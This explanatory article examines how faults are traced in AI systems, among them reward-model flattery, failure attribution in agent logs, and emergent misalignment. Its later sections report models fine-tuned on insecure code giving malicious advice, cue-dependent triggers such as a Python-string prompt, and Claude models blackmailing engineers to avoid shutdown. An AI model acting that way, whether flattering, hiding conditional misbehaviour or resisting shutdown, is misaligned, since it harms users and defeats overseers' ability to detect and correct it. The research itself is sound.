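|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −5 | Reward model |
| 8 | 8 | 3 | −5 | 0 | Ratings |
| 8 | 6 | 3 | −3 | −2 | Both |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | −3 | +3 | Both, cancelling out |

Training uses only R, so it favours responses where R exceeds U, whichever gap is responsible. Imagine 1,000 answers that deserve between 3 and 7. The reward model scores 990 of them correctly. The other ten deserve 3 but score 8, five because raters overvalue them and five because the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgement. Choosing the highest-scoring answer always produces one of those ten, although they are only 1% of the answers, and the score of 8 doesn't show whether the error came from the raters or the reward model.

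Real reward models do not score out of 10, and their scores have no natural zero, so the company would do better to compare each response with a reference answer to the same prompt. If the reward model scores a flattering answer 2.2 higher than a plain one, it predicts that raters will choose the flattering answer 90% of the time. If new raters choose it only half the time, H − R is −2.2.

One new rating is weak evidence because raters often disagree. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts, pairs of them agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with their hired raters only about 40% of the time. A company therefore needs several new ratings for each response and a measure of how often the raters agree.

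### What new raters reveal

Bharadwaj and colleagues collected this kind of evidence for five features of style: flattery, length, jargon, vagueness and the use of lists. They made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one of these features and took the majority vote of three people on each pair. The models' choices differed from the majority's in 39.4% of cases, but the pattern varied greatly between features.

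The reward models preferred answers with lists 89.5% of the time and disagreed with people on only about 15% of pairs. In training pairs where only one answer had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5% of the time. The preference for lists therefore seems to come from people. Whether it is an error depends on U, which the study did not measure.

Raters in the training data had a much weaker preference for jargon, choosing the answer that contained it 54.4% of the time. But the reward models' choices conflicted with the new raters' on more than half of the pairs, so much of that error seems to come from the reward models.

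The reward models matched how often people prefer flattery but not when they do, so averages alone make them look more accurate than they are. As noted earlier, people and reward models each chose the flattering answer about half the time. They disagreed on roughly 40% of individual pairs, not far from the 50% that two coin tosses would give.

However, a reward model can be right when it disagrees with a human label. *RLTHF* (2025) describes training a reward model on all the human labels in two datasets and then reversing every label that conflicted with the model's scores. This reversed 25% of the labels in the conversation dataset and 20% in the summary dataset. Policies trained on the altered labels improved more than those trained on the originals. A plausible explanation is that a model fitted to thousands of choices averages out careless mistakes, though it would not correct a mistake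 that most raters share.

### When the ratings are at fault

The 2019 project that produced the sign error also had a shared mistake of this kind. Its summarisation model learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. Ziegler and colleagues found this worrying and suspected that many raters were checking for copied sentences because that was a fast way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

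More ratings from the same workforce would have made the model look even better. Ziegler and colleagues call that kind of evaluation "perilous", since it shows only that the model has learned to please those raters. They found the problem by examining the summaries directly. The researchers had told the raters to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, so part of the U − H gap came from the instructions rather than the raters.

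*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) also suggests that working conditions may shift all raters' judgements in the same direction. If tired raters skim, for example, a warm opening may impress them more than a correction halfway down. Hiring more tired raters would not help, even if each one judged independently. The paper calls this source of error plausible and testable and proposes an audit, but does not establish how large the effect is. A sensible precaution is to have the new raters work under different conditions from the original ones.

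### What reward models inherit

Some of the H − R gap predates the ratings. A reward model usually starts as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that it keeps some of that model's leanings. They had ten leading reward models, each built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love" and the one built on Llama to versions of "Freedom".

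Across 27 positively worded versions of the question, Llama-based reward models tended to rank words about individual achievement higher, while Gemma-based models tended to rank words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed in 27 negatively worded versions, which asked for things like the worst thing ever, as expected if the models differ in what they value. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to these words, even before post-training.

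They then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The difference was widest at the start and narrowed during training, but it remained with about 77,000 comparisons, and removing it took roughly 100,000. Reward models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that much data. An outside pair of reward models, trained with a method that preserves more of the base model, showed a large difference even after more than 630,000 comparisons.

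This is strong evidence about the source, because the ratings were the same and only the base model changed. It does not show which reward model was closer to the raters. The training comparisons may have contained little about love or freedom, which would have left each base model's existing preferences in place. Only new ratings on those questions could show which preferences raters share. The tests also used mostly one-word answers, so they are weak evidence of how much the bias would matter in a long response.

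Another source is the choice of responses that raters see. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models favour the style of familiar language models, and noted that a few model families dominate the open preference datasets. A policy that already writes in that style may get inflated scores regardless of the quality of its answers. An engineer comparing two policies with such a reward model could mistake a familiar style for better training.

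### Which responses to test

New ratings can still mislead if they cover the wrong responses. Developers usually check a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but training leads the policy to write responses that the set may not contain. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove that such an audit can mislead even when the auditor knows U exactly for every response in the set. They construct four cases that have the same reward model, attempted correction and audit results, and differ only in the starting policy. After training, the correction works cleanly in the first case, works but increases another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and goes too far in the fourth.

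They also produced such a replacement in practice by training a small Llama model with a public reward model and subtracting a penalty for length from the reward. As they raised the penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so reinforcement learning with that reward model was not enough on its own to cause the damage.

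Reward models tend to score confident wording higher, but the length penalty, which discourages the extra words that express doubt, turned that preference into a problem. Somebody who saw only the final model might well have blamed the reward model for favouring overconfident answers, and would have been only partly right. Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor can distinguish their four outcomes by examining what the policies write before and after the correction, provided the auditor measures true quality and every other bias that matters. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with all of that evidence.

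### Evidence that would settle a case

For the flattering assistant, the easiest evidence to get is in the training records. Engineers can check the sign and weight of each term in the code, plot the reward model's average score during training, and measure how often the starting model flattered. If the reward model scores flattery lower than plain answers but flattery increased during reinforcement learning, the likely cause is another reward signal or the code. The signals' names are no more reliable than the names of Alice's variables, as OpenAI's Nerdy reward showed.

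If the reward model does score flattering answers higher, new raters can compare pairs of the assistant's current answers that differ only in praise. If the raters don't prefer the flattering answers, the company can train another reward model on the same ratings, starting from a different base model. If the new reward model doesn't score flattery higher, the bias probably came from the original base model. If it does, the cause may be the ratings, the choice of responses that raters saw, or something the two base models share.

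If the new raters share the preference, the company needs an audit by people who have enough time to check the budget in the business plan and a written standard for judging the answer. That standard cannot come from recordings of raters, users or the assistant, because it is a kind of normative assumption, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed behaviour cannot provide. Unless the company has decided how much criticism to give up for a warmer tone, it cannot tell whether its raters are wrong, even if it can check that its reward model matches their judgments.

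## Whether repairing one component shows where the fault lies

Engineers who cannot locate a fault by watching a system can change one part and watch again. For the flattering assistant, they could swap in a reward model that scores praise fairly. But building a better part is expensive, and engineers don't know in advance which part is worth improving. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) used a less expensive method: they paid people to correct a component's output by hand, then fed the corrected output back into the system.

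### Repairing a captioning system by hand

The researchers worked on the captioning system that described a blender on top of a cake. The system consists of a detector, a language model and a reranker. The detector lists both objects and activities, using only the 1,000 most common words in its training captions.

Nushi and colleagues took 1,000 photographs from a public collection and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to rate the captions. A caption counted as satisfactory if most raters gave it 4 or 5 out of 5. Other workers simulated the repairs:

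- For the detector, they looked at the photograph, deleted wrong words from the list and added missing ones.
- For the language model, they marked sentences that were badly written or described implausible situations, and the researchers removed those. They did not see the photograph, because the language model does not either.
- For the reranker, they looked at the photograph and the ten leading captions and picked up to three. The most popular choice became the new caption.

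After each repair, the rest of the system ran as usual and raters judged the result. Making and evaluating all the repairs cost $1,850.

| Repaired part | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had assumed that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker. They could already read the output of every stage, so they learned something from the repairs that they had not learned from observation.

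However, the gain from repairing a part does not measure how much of the fault lies in that part. The reranker comes last, so a person doing its job can compensate for mistakes made by earlier parts. If the detector reports a kite that isn't there, and nine of the ten leading captions mention it, a worker can pick the tenth. That choice undoes the detector's mistake, but the gain is attributed to repairing the reranker. Workers can't always compensate in this way, since for 19.2% of the photographs, most workers found no suitable caption among the ten.

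### Why the total can mislead

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from repairing everything. This near match in the averages does not show that each bad caption had only one faulty part. Suppose there are 20 bad captions. Repairing either the detector or the reranker would fix ten of them, and the other ten need both repairs. Each repair alone fixes ten captions and the two together fix all 20, so the gains add up exactly even though none of the 20 failures has a single source.

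The blender caption is a real case of mixed responsibility. Nushi and colleagues say that nobody could separate the three components' contributions by examining the output. They recommend testing repairs in combination, since repairing only one of two entangled components may bring little improvement. The table covers five of the eight possible combinations but omits the three pairs, and a Shapley calculation would need those too.

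Some repairs made the captions worse. When workers corrected only the activity words, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. That is a difference of only seven photographs, so it could be chance, but five automatic measures that compare the captions with human-written ones also fell slightly. Correcting only the objects raised the share to 69.1%, more than the 68.0% from correcting both. The language model often could not build a sensible sentence around the right verb, and wrote things like "A woman holding an office".

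Individual photographs give clearer evidence. In one, which showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. Correcting the list made the caption less accurate, because the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and described a person instead. Nushi and colleagues call this non-monotonic error, meaning that improving one component makes the whole system worse. Someone who tried only that repair might conclude that the detector had been right.

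In the correction cascade described earlier, repairing the first model made the system worse because the second model had learned to cancel the first one's error. The teddy bear example shows that a repair can make a system worse even without this kind of adaptation, if a later component handles an unusual but correct input badly.

Even with all three parts repaired, about 13% of captions were unsatisfactory. For example, the system could not mention the guitar in one photograph because its vocabulary lacked the word. That fault came from a design decision about what the parts could pass to one another, so correcting any one part's output would not reveal it.

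The method works only if the system has separate parts with clearly defined inputs and outputs, and if people can read what passes between them. People can't correct a list of several thousand activations the way they can correct a list of words.

### Assigning blame without repairs

In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) avoid the need for human repairs by disturbing the system's input and checking which components react badly. Their main example is a vision system for railway maintenance vehicles. A detector finds objects near the track and passes some of them to five classifiers, one of which reads speed signs. The researchers add artificial fog, snow, blur or noise to a photograph and compare each component's output before and after.

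These comparisons use metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a component's outputs for two related inputs should compare. They let engineers test a component without knowing the right answer. The detector must not find objects in the fog that it did not find in the clear picture. For objects that it finds in both, it must keep the same label and draw boxes with an overlap above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. A classifier must give the same label both times. The test counts as a failure if any component breaks any of its rules. Blame then follows from two formulas:

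FCᵢ = failed tests in which component i broke a rule / all failed tests

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (FC₁ + … + FCₘ)

Suppose 100 tests fail. The detector broke a rule in 80 of them, and the speed-sign classifier broke one in 40. Their FC values are 0.8 and 0.4, so the detector receives two-thirds of the blame and the classifier one-third.

In the railway tests, the detector scored highest under all ten reported disturbances. With fog, the scores were 0.45 for the detector, 0.30 for the speed-sign classifier and 0.10 for a signal classifier. Under the second formula, the scores for each disturbance should add up to 1, but the fog scores add up to 0.85, and those for one kind of noise add up to about 0.10. The scores may rank the components correctly, but they are not the shares of blame that the formula defines.

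The procedure can also blame the wrong component. When a test fails, it adds a point against any component that ran on one picture but not the other. Suppose fog shifts one of the detector's boxes, causing the test to fail, and also hides a speed sign. The speed-sign classifier doesn't run on the foggy picture, so it gets a point for a sign that the detector missed. The detector gets no point for the missing sign, because its rules allow it to find fewer objects in fog.

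Chowdhury and D'Souza also tested three image classifiers whose true accuracy they knew. Their estimates were fairly close, at 1.3 to 1.9 points too high. But they named a small custom network as the weakest, when VGG16, a standard design, was slightly less accurate, at 79.8% against 80.0%.

These checks detect only inconsistency, which is their bigger limitation for a misspecified objective. A reward model that always scores flattery 0.41 too high makes the same error before and after each disturbance, so it passes the checks. Engineers could add a rule that extra praise must not change the score, but they would have to suspect flattery already.

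Chowdhury and D'Souza describe their scores as correlations and say that a high score does not establish responsibility. Liu and Chen propose four levels of evidence, from lowest to highest: a recorded outcome, poor performance against a stated reference, an association with one subsystem, and a cause. SETA can reach the third level. The fourth would normally require changing the suspected component, as Nushi and colleagues did.

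### Naming the responsible agent

Agent scaffolding meets both conditions for human repair unusually well because agents pass text to one another. Researchers have therefore tried to use an agent system's log to find the source of its failure, a task they call failure attribution.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the first widely used test, called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that tried to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. An algorithm assembled most of the systems automatically. People designed the other one, Magentic-One, and its logs are much longer. For each failure, the researchers recorded which agent was responsible and at which step, using this definition:

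responsible step = the earliest step t at which replacing the agent's action with a correct one would turn failure into success

In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, and another used it to compare two rankings at step 16. The resulting count, reported at step 19, was wrong, but the benchmark lists step 16 as the source of the error.

The definition describes a repair, but nobody carried one out. Instead, three experts spent about 84 hours reading the logs and judging what would have happened. They were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion.

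Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to do the same job. With GPT-4o, the best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the best method for steps named the right step 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have averaged about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. Newer systems do much better:

| Method | Right step, automatically built systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|
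| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, reading step by step | 15.3–25.5% | 7.0–8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The GPT-5.6 and Claude results come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Claude Opus 5 had the highest score for naming the agent at fault, 82.1% on Magentic-One. Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have included only 28 Magentic-One logs, so a different result on one log would change a score by 3.6 points.

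In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network of the same name on the internal activations of an open model as it processed failure logs. The network reached 91.4% on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, after training on other logs from that benchmark, while GPT-5.6 Luna reached 63.6% without such training. For the results in the table, ReCast was trained on a separate collection, so they are probably a better guide to how it would do on an unfamiliar system.

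Some low scores reflect missing records. The Who&When logs contain what agents wrote but not the full prompts and context they received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failures with complete records. Their best method for reading the logs identified the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. This supports the view that good records make tracing possible, though 30% accuracy on steps is still low.

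The number of steps after the mistake may matter too. In the Magentic-One logs, the same method found 52% of the responsible steps that fell in the last third of a log, but 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that early planning mistakes show up only after later work has failed. This is some of the best evidence here that a chain of learned components can hide where a fault began, even from someone who can read every message.

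Chen and colleagues also define the responsible step differently. If one agent invents a fact and a second agent is supposed to check facts but misses the error, they blame the second agent, because the system could still have recovered until then. The Who&When definition blames the first agent if a correct fact would have led to success. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, adding a checker can therefore move the blame from the original mistake to the checker, even if nothing else changes. A company that applied this rule to its flattering assistant would record a failure of its sycophancy filter and might never record the reward model behind the flattery as a cause.

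### Rerunning a failure after a repair

The definition of a responsible step is testable if engineers can restart the system from the middle of a task. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *DoVer* with a system called Magentic-One. Its Orchestrator agent makes plans and instructs other agents, such as the web-browsing WebSurfer. A language model picked a suspicious step and rewrote the plan or instruction there. The system then ran from that step three times, with everything before it unchanged.

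The researchers counted a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded. They counted it as refuted if the agents followed the new instruction in at least two runs but made little or no progress. Across three sets of tasks, they tested 234 suspicions:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Validated | 49 | 21% |
| Partly validated | 16 | 7% |
| Refuted | 46 | 20% |
| Inconclusive | 123 | 53% |

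Rerunning a task after a repair can expose a plausible but wrong reading of the log, as it did in one of the refuted cases. The suspected fault was that WebSurfer had failed to find a data file. The repair was an instruction to open the file, but WebSurfer had already opened it, and the task failed again.

Many results were inconclusive because agents often could not carry out the repair. One repair was an instruction for WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of a web page, but it had no tool for doing so. After the researchers added that tool and improved WebSurfer's handling of PDF files, new instructions alone solved three of these cases. As with the corrected activity words in the captioning system, a sensible repair had failed because of a weakness in another part.

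A validated suspicion can still be wrong, because a rerun can succeed by luck. If an unchanged rerun would succeed 30% of the time, a useless repair would still pass the two-out-of-three test about 22% of the time. Comparing each repair with unchanged reruns from the same step would correct for this. Ma and colleagues also found that several different repairs could each fix the same failure, so a successful repair shows that a step was one place to intervene, but not that it was the only source of the failure.

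They argue that naming a single step is often the wrong task. They reviewed 29 of the Who&When labels and considered 14 uncertain. Nine of those logs contained several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In other cases, two agents shared the error. For example, the Orchestrator told WebSurfer to click a control that did not exist, and WebSurfer clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. GPT-5 agreed with 53% of the labels they considered certain and only 7% of the uncertain ones. Some of the low accuracy in this field therefore comes from the labels rather than the models.

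In tests by Chen and colleagues, reruns raised accuracy on steps only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3%. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does not use reruns. A language model proposes repairs that may involve several steps, including an action that no agent took, and judges whether each repair would have solved the problem. This takes less computation and allows for joint causes, but it relies on the model's opinion of what would have happened, which a rerun would test.

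### Stages of training inside one network

After training, the flattering assistant doesn't contain a reward model that could be removed and replaced. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the same weights, so no set of weights belongs to one stage alone. A company can swap its system prompt or output filter in minutes, but it must train the model again to replace a training stage.

Saved checkpoints allow something like a rerun. The company can go back to the checkpoint before a suspected stage, correct the data or reward, and repeat that stage and all later ones. Murray and colleagues did this on a smaller scale when they retrained Tülu 3 without suspect examples.

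But training meets only the first condition for human repair, that each stage has a clear input and output. The output is a checkpoint of billions of numbers. A worker can delete "computer" from a list of words but cannot edit a checkpoint into what fine-tuning should have produced, so engineers can correct only what goes into a stage.

Repeating the later stages also changes what happens in them. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the responses it learns from, so a repaired starting point leads to different responses and scores. Take the assistant that flatters in 10% of responses before reinforcement learning and 87% afterwards, with a reward gap of 0.41 and β at 0.1. Suppose that better example responses would lower the starting rate to 2%, and that a repaired reward model would have no gap:

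| Repair | Flattery before reinforcement learning | Flattery after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 87% |
| Example responses | 2% | 55% |
| Reward model | 10% | 10% |
| Both | 2% | 2% |

Repairing the example responses alone lowers the final rate of flattery by 32 points, and repairing the reward model alone lowers it by 77. Repairing both lowers it by 85 points rather than 109, so better examples lower it by only 8 points once the reward model is repaired. The average gains in the captioning system nearly added up, but there is no reason to expect the same of training stages. An engineer who repaired only the example responses would still see flattery in more than half of the answers, and might wrongly conclude that the examples had been fine.

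To find out whether added stages hide a fault, researchers would have to introduce one themselves, so that they knew its source. They could take an open model with public data and code and introduce a bias toward flattery in either the example responses, the ratings or the weights on the reward signals. They could then finish training in four ways: with no correction, with a sycophancy penalty, with a penalty and a data filter, and with both of these followed by another round of fine-tuning. Combining the three sources with the four ways of finishing gives 12 kinds of model, or 60 models if each is trained five times.

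Investigators who did not know the source would then try to identify it. One group would have only the finished model, a second would also have the checkpoints, data and reward scores, and a third would have all of that plus enough computing power to repair stages and rerun them. The researchers would need to adjust the planted bias so that all 60 models flattered equally often. Otherwise a correction might seem to hide the source when it had only made the flattery rarer and harder to study.

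If only the first group did worse as corrections accumulated, added components would hide the source from outsiders but not from a developer with good records. If the third group did worse too, the source would be hidden in the stronger sense, because even repairing and retraining would not reliably reveal it. The researchers could also plant two biases that produce noticeable flattery only together, and see whether investigators name both or stop at the first repair that works.

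## Whether corrective training removes a fault or confines it

Repeating a stage of training is expensive, so a company that finds a fault late may prefer to train the finished model further on good examples. If the fault then disappears from the company's tests, it may be gone, or it may be confined to situations the tests don't cover. Anyone who later encounters a confined fault will struggle to trace it, because the company's records will list it as fixed. The most detailed evidence on this question concerns a fault much worse than flattery.

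### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow set of bad examples produces many kinds of misbehaviour not found in the examples.

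Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3-mini by reinforcement learning on a deliberately misspecified objective, using a grader that favoured inaccurate answers. This led to broad misbehaviour in many of the subjects they tried.

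"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" examines why fine-tuning GPT-4o on flawed examples makes it misbehave more broadly. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 whose activity had risen, then strengthened each one to see whether it made the model misbehave. The feature with the strongest effect was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The paper proposes that a network learns to imitate many characters in pretraining. On this account, imitating a bad character makes the flawed examples easier to predict, so fine-tuning strengthens that character along with its other habits.

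### Restoring good behaviour with 120 examples

Wang and colleagues then trained the insecure-code model on secure code. After 35 steps, or about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers to their test questions still counted as misaligned. After the same number of steps on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, 0.5% did. On these figures, a company could repair the model without finding the bad data.

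The model repaired with health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the model repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that good examples from another subject mainly suppress the spread of the misbehaviour, while good examples from the same subject do more to reverse the original training. They also caution that their result covers only this kind of misalignment, which was already known and easy to detect.

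### Misbehaviour that needs a cue

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated such repairs. They then asked the eight open questions of the standard test, such as how to make a quick buck, both as written and with a detail that recalled the bad training data. Conditional misalignment is misbehaviour that appears only with such a cue.

The first remedy tested was to mix the bad data with good data. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. GPT-4o trained on this mixture gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

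In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The cue was a system prompt that asked for every answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside a line of code:

| Insecure code in the training data | Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Standard questions | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
| 20% | With the coding prompt | 22.3% | 31.2% |
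| 90% | With the coding prompt | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Cutting the insecure code from 90% of the data to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour under the coding prompt by only about a tenth. On some individual questions, the rate was higher with a moderate share of insecure code than with a large one. An engineer who removed part of the bad data and looked at one of those questions could see misbehaviour increase, and might wrongly conclude that the data was not the cause.

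The second remedy, later training on good data as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate without it. But the counts are small. Three models each answered eight questions 100 times, so 0.41% is about ten of 2,400 answers, compared with about one without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar pattern with other benign data and with another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so the remaining misalignment is probably real. Still, this experiment is better evidence that later training removes nearly all of the fault than that it hides much of it.

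One explanation is that fine-tuning on bad examples both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it habits tied to particular contexts. In the original experiments on GPT-4o, where no remedy was applied, a coding context already raised the rate of misaligned answers from 20% to 65%. On this account, mixing in good data removed the general tendency, which was the part that standard tests could detect, and left a conditional habit that was already there.

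### Inoculation prompting

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, keeps the bad examples but changes their prompts. During training, developers add an instruction that requests or permits the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. If the instruction already accounts for the insecure code, training pushes the model less toward becoming malicious in general.

Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models behaved much better with no system prompt, but misbehaved again under some harmless prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". These prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

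The triggers were even stranger in an experiment on identity. The training data included 90 innocent-looking questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same formatting as those 90. The inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" brought this close to zero in most models. Putting that prompt back raised it to nearly 100%, and the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also brought the name back in some models. Inoculation had therefore created a stronger trigger than the untreated models had. The wording of the prompt clearly matters, because with a different inoculation prompt only close variants brought the name back.

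Less misalignment remained when training was more like reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 learned from deliberately wrong trivia answers. When it had written those answers itself (on-policy training), the inoculation prompt produced 11.6% misaligned answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written them. Harmless and opposite prompts produced none. On-policy training also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

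Training on answers with written reasoning also reduced misalignment, though most of the improvement came from something else about the answers or their format. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 18.4% of the time after training on answers that another model had written without reasoning, and 3.1% after training on answers with their full reasoning. When the reasoning was deleted from those same answers before training, the rate was 6.3%, so the reasoning text itself accounts for about three points of the drop.

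These are small fine-tuning experiments, and Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning. They cite a 2025 Anthropic study that did, which found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has started to use the method in training Claude. In the same study, safety training on chat prompts removed the misalignment from chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent, so confinement also occurs outside small experiments.

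### Mistaking the trigger for the cause

Suppose a customer builds a coding tool on the model trained with 20% insecure code, and the tool starts recommending crimes. It stops when the customer deletes the instruction to answer as a Python string, and starts again when the customer restores it. This careful ablation suggests that the customer's own system prompt is the cause.

The prompt is a real cause in the sense that the misbehaviour needs it. The other half of the explanation appears only if somebody gives the same prompt to a model that never saw the bad data. Dubiński and colleagues ran that comparison with GPT-4.1 and a set of insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. The cue was a prompt that described the question as preparation for a class:

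| Training data | Ordinary prompt | Teaching prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

Someone who sees only the bottom row will blame the teaching prompt, and someone who sees only the right-hand column will blame the data. All four cells together show that the prompt and the data are jointly the cause. A customer cannot produce the top row without a second model, but the developer can if it has a reason to suspect that dataset.

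Standard tests may miss a fault that remains after corrective training. If the fine-tuning data mixes good and bad examples, a developer who compares the checkpoints before and after fine-tuning will see almost no misaligned answers in either, and will conclude that the stage did no harm. If good training follows the bad, the developer will see the fault appear and then go away. When it turns up again in a customer's tool months later, it will look like a new fault with a recent cause.

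The flattering assistant's answers to legal questions, described earlier, misled engineers in a similar way. Corrective training adds to the confusion by leaving a record that suggests the fault is gone. Suppose most of the ratings that favoured praise were for short stories, and the company trains the assistant on candid answers about business plans until it passes the company's tests. If the assistant then gushes over a business plan written as a story, engineers will think the company has already fixed the problem with the old ratings.

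### When the trigger leads back to the data

Corrective training that confines a fault to a cue can also make its source easier to trace than in the untreated model. If a model recommends robbery only when asked for a Python string, an investigator has a strong hint that its training data contained insecure code, which would be missing if it recommended robbery in any conversation. If a company has 40 fine-tuning datasets and that template appears in three, it can set the other 37 aside at first and retrain without each of the three in turn. A tool such as TURF could search the datasets for the template.

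The hint is useful only after a tester has come across the cue. Dubiński and colleagues think that a tester who does not know the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue, and that trying every possible cue may be impractical. They suggest automated searches such as SURF. Inoculation prompting weakens the hint further, because the phrase "maximally truth-seeking" has no obvious connection to code.

Investigators can also look inside the model for a trace that does not depend on the cue. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though their standard test still showed no misalignment. The feature is therefore a promising warning sign, but it does little to identify the source, since it rose after training on either insecure code or wrong health advice. The wider pattern of features is somewhat more informative,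 because obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, and subtly wrong advice a feature for understatement.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that identifies the subject of the training data. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averaged the change in its activity over the first five tokens (words or parts of words) of each text. They then translated that average into words. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the top words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". An AI investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as one that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

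However, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. Such dilution also made misbehaviour disappear from answers to the standard questions. A developer with diluted bad data may therefore lose both the visible symptom and the best internal clue to its source, leaving only a feature that indicates some kind of problem.

### How far corrective training carries over

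Whether a correction removes a fault may depend on how widely the correction generalises. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic after Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour in three tests of this kind fell only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also discussed the ethics of the choice, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

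Training on scenarios close to the test did not improve the results of separate, broader audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training.

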